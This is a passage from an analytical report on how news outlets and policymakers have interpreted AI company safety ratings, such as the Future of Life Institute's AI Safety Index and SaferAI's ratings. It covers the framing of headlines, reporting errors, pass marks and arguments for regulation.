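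The Future of Life Institute has also changed its emphasis between editions. The title of its December 2024 press release mentioned only safety gaps. A year later, the title put the safety shortfall first and the leading companies' growing advantage second. In July 2026, the institute opened its key findings with the highest-graded companies.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headlines changed in the same direction. In December 2025 its headline was *AI Companies Falling Short of Global Safety Standards, Study Finds*, with no mention of a leader. Its July 2026 headline began *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* and included only in its second half that no company had earned more than a C+.

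The Guardian and TIME didn't report a caveat about the ranking. Hardin warned in July 2025 that the Index scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. The two Chinese companies' failing grades may therefore partly reflect how they are governed.

### "Most harmful" and "safest"

The Independent promised in a headline to reveal the "most harmful" AI, but the story never identifies one, and nobody quoted in it uses the phrase. The story comes closest with a remark that Alibaba Cloud had the lowest overall grade, just behind DeepSeek. Their scores were 0.98 and 1.02.

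Even a large gap wouldn't have justified the headline, because only one of the Index's six domains covers current harms. A company can come last because it publishes very little, however much or little harm its products do. Cumming attributed that edition's low scores for current harms largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, came second overall. A reader who took the ranking as a measure of how harmful each company's products were would have concluded that OpenAI was one of the least harmful companies.

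One article in the sample ran under two headlines. Tech Brew published Kulp's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) with a headline about the industry as a whole. Fortune republished it under a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. That was accurate, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also received an F. Fortune may have picked the names its readers would recognize.

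Press coverage can also make a good rank sound like a stronger result than it is. In December 2024, TIME ran a headline asking which AI companies were the safest and least safe. It reported Anthropic's C and said there was room for improvement "among even the industry's safest players". That wording is fair if "safest" means safer than the other five companies, but a reader could also take it to mean that Anthropic is safe, which the panel hadn't concluded.

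### Journalists supply a pass mark

Other stories focused on the C+ itself. eWeek, which writes for business technology buyers, opened by reporting that none of the nine companies had done better. It told buyers to ask vendors for recent test results, incident-response procedures and an explanation of any change to their safety commitments. It also warned that the evidence only went up to 3 June, two months before the story appeared. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) called Anthropic's first place in both ratings "damning with faint praise".

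Journalists often go further and say that everyone failed, although the raters haven't published a pass mark. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported that Anthropic had a D for existential safety. American schools usually count a D as a poor pass, but Axios explained that here it meant Anthropic had no adequate strategy. City AM's *AI giants ‘fundamentally unprepared’ for dangers of human level intelligence* reported that no company had a "passing mark" for existential risk, although the best grade was a D.

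Both outlets were imprecise about what the letter grade meant but right about the panel's opinion, since reviewers had found no robust strategy at any company. A journalist who described the D as a narrow pass would have been closer to the grade's literal meaning but would have misled readers about the danger. The institute could prevent this problem by stating which grade it considers adequate.

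The press was treating scores as passes or failures before the Index appeared. Lazzaro's (2023) Fortune article, *AI’s big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*, summed up the first Foundation Model Transparency Index with "everyone failed". Meta came first with 54 points out of 100, and the average was 37. The Stanford researchers were counting disclosures, and a count has no natural pass mark, although the same scores would fail many school exams.

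### Mistakes in the coverage

The sample contains several errors, and they affect rankings and grades alike.

- **Two companies swapped.** eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in July 2026. It was the other way round. The story contradicts itself, because it also places xAI seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeated the mistake, even though it printed DeepSeek's score of 0.47 and its F.
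- **Old grades presented as new.** On 3 December 2025, Jain (2025) reported the new edition for the investor site Stocktwits with the grades from July, and Asianet Newsable ran the same story. Readers learned that Google DeepMind had a C- and the Chinese companies had Fs. In the new edition Google DeepMind had a C, and no company had an F overall.
- **A changed method overlooked.** Semafor reported in July 2025 that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" the previous October, and that Meta had since leapfrogged Google DeepMind. SaferAI had in fact changed its criteria, its scale and the evidence it counted. TIME did tell its readers that a more detailed method accounted for some of the differences.
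- **Reading mistaken for testing.** TIME's first version of Chow's story misstated how SaferAI had graded the companies. A correction explained that SaferAI's researchers had assessed the companies' efforts to find flaws in their models, and hadn't attacked the models themselves.
- **An error inherited from the rater.** Krishan gave the best grade for existential safety in July 2026 as a C-, when it was a D+. The institute's own text contains the same mistake.

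Readers could easily catch most of these mistakes if the score and date appeared beside each grade. For example, a reader who sees 0.47 next to DeepSeek and 0.88 next to Z.ai can tell that Z.ai scored higher.

### What reaches policymakers

There is much less evidence about policymakers than about the press. The sample covers news stories but not hearings, bills, consultations or official reports, so it can't show how often legislators cite the grades, or whether they prefer a company's rank among its rivals or its shortfall against a fixed standard. The available evidence shows that the grades reach people close to policymaking, but not that anyone has acted on them.

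The raters want governments to pay attention. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that its ratings fill a gap until governments do their own assessments. SaferAI designed the first version to be compatible with the EU's AI Act and with the Hiroshima Process, the G7's set of international principles.

MLex, a news service that covers regulation for specialists, reported on both ratings in *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Its summary began with the finding that companies' frameworks were generally improving but "wholly inadequate", then named the top scorers. MLex attached both organisations' documents. It also reported that Meta's SaferAI score had risen from 14% to 22%, but didn't mention the change of method.

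United Nations University, a UN research institution, published a commentary on the December 2024 grades. It described the technology giants as failing and Anthropic, with a "still-modest C grade", as the only bright spot. The Index has therefore been used within an international body, though the university studies policy rather than making it.

Stanford HAI included the Foundation Model Transparency Index among the main findings of its 2026 survey of AI, which is written partly for policymakers. It reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 and concluded that companies had become less transparent. An average suits a reader who is thinking about the whole industry, but the questions and the companies had also changed, so the numbers don't fully support that conclusion. An absolute score, like a rank, can mislead policymakers if nobody tells them that the test has changed.

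### First place as a selling point

In news coverage, the leading companies made little of their rank. Anthropic came first in both December 2024 and December 2025, but didn't respond to TIME the first time or to Reuters the second. OpenAI came second in December 2025, and its statement to Reuters was about its research and testing. News stories can't establish whether Anthropic or any other company has cited its rank in marketing or investor documents.

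Google DeepMind complained to TIME in July 2025 that the two ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account. This objection is about the evidence, so it would apply equally to a ranking. Companies will also argue over individual points when they can. Lazzaro reports that eight of the ten companies in the first transparency index contested their scores, asking for an average of 8.75 more points and getting 1.25.

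The fixed scale may be one reason for the leaders' silence. If Anthropic advertised that it had come first, anyone who looked up the result would find a C+. On a curve, the same scores would have earned it an A. Absolute grades therefore give the leader less to boast about, which is useful if the leader isn't safe enough, but they also weaken the commercial reward that is supposed to make companies compete on safety.

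### What each message might do

Ranking a company first could reassure people who ought to stay concerned. In the sample, stories that named Anthropic as the leader generally printed a poor grade as well, so their readers had reason to stay concerned. The risk is greater when other people repeat the result, because "ranked first for safety" is short and sounds complete without the grade.

The message that "everyone fails" could instead breed resignation. Axios ended its December 2025 story by remarking that "the sprinters appear to be winning", after noting that even if American companies improved, the world would still depend on China and others to do the same. A reader who concludes that every company is inadequate and nobody can stop them may see no point in preferring the more careful ones or asking the rest to improve. Format experiments have compared how well people find the best and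 worst performers, not whether bad news makes them give up.

Specific advice would probably help readers know what to ask for. Tegan Maharaj, who has served on every panel, told TIME in 2024 that there was "low-hanging fruit", and that Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta could adopt existing guidelines for assessing risk. In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), the safety engineer John McDermid also treated the low scores as a starting point, calling them "not unexpected" before discussing what safe deployment would need.

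A third concern is that uniform failure makes the case for regulating everyone look stronger than it is. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, openly uses the grades to argue for regulation. He told Hardin that the July 2025 results showed self-regulation wasn't working and that binding standards were the only solution. In December he told Tech Brew that he wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for AI, which would require companies to convince experts a model was safe before selling it. According to NBC News Clone's *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, a reworded copy of an NBC News story, he also blamed the many low grades entirely on AI being less regulated than sandwiches.

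The grades support part of this argument. If voluntary promises have left every company short of what the danger requires, there is a reason to consider compulsory ones. But low grades don't show which law would work. They don't show that a lack of regulation caused them either, since Hardin's own press release says that China already regulates advanced AI, and its companies still failed. (Chinese rules may deal with different dangers, or the companies may meet them without telling the public.)

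A law that applies to every company can still burden some more than others. A duty to publish a safety framework, for example, would mostly affect the four companies in the July 2026 Index that haven't published one.

Critics can also dismiss the verdict as advocacy. Axios reported in July 2026 that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. The Guardian called it a group that campaigns for safer technology. Reuters noted that Elon Musk, whose company xAI is among those graded, was an early supporter. NBC's reporter disclosed having a fellowship funded by a journalism centre that had received money from the institute, and said the centre had no input into the reporting.

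This matters more for the claim that every company fails than for the claim that Anthropic is first, though it doesn't show that any grade is wrong. Someone who thinks the panel is too strict with every company can still accept its ranking, but has no reason to accept that a C+ is inadequate.

A rater can partly answer the charge that its grades are only opinion by using a standard that someone else wrote. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for AI companies, and six leading companies published their safety policies on the same day at its request. Fifteen academics and other specialists then scored the policies against the government's list, in an analysis published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. No company met more than 82% of the list. A minister could hardly dismiss that shortfall as a campaigner's opinion,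 because the government had chosen the practices itself.
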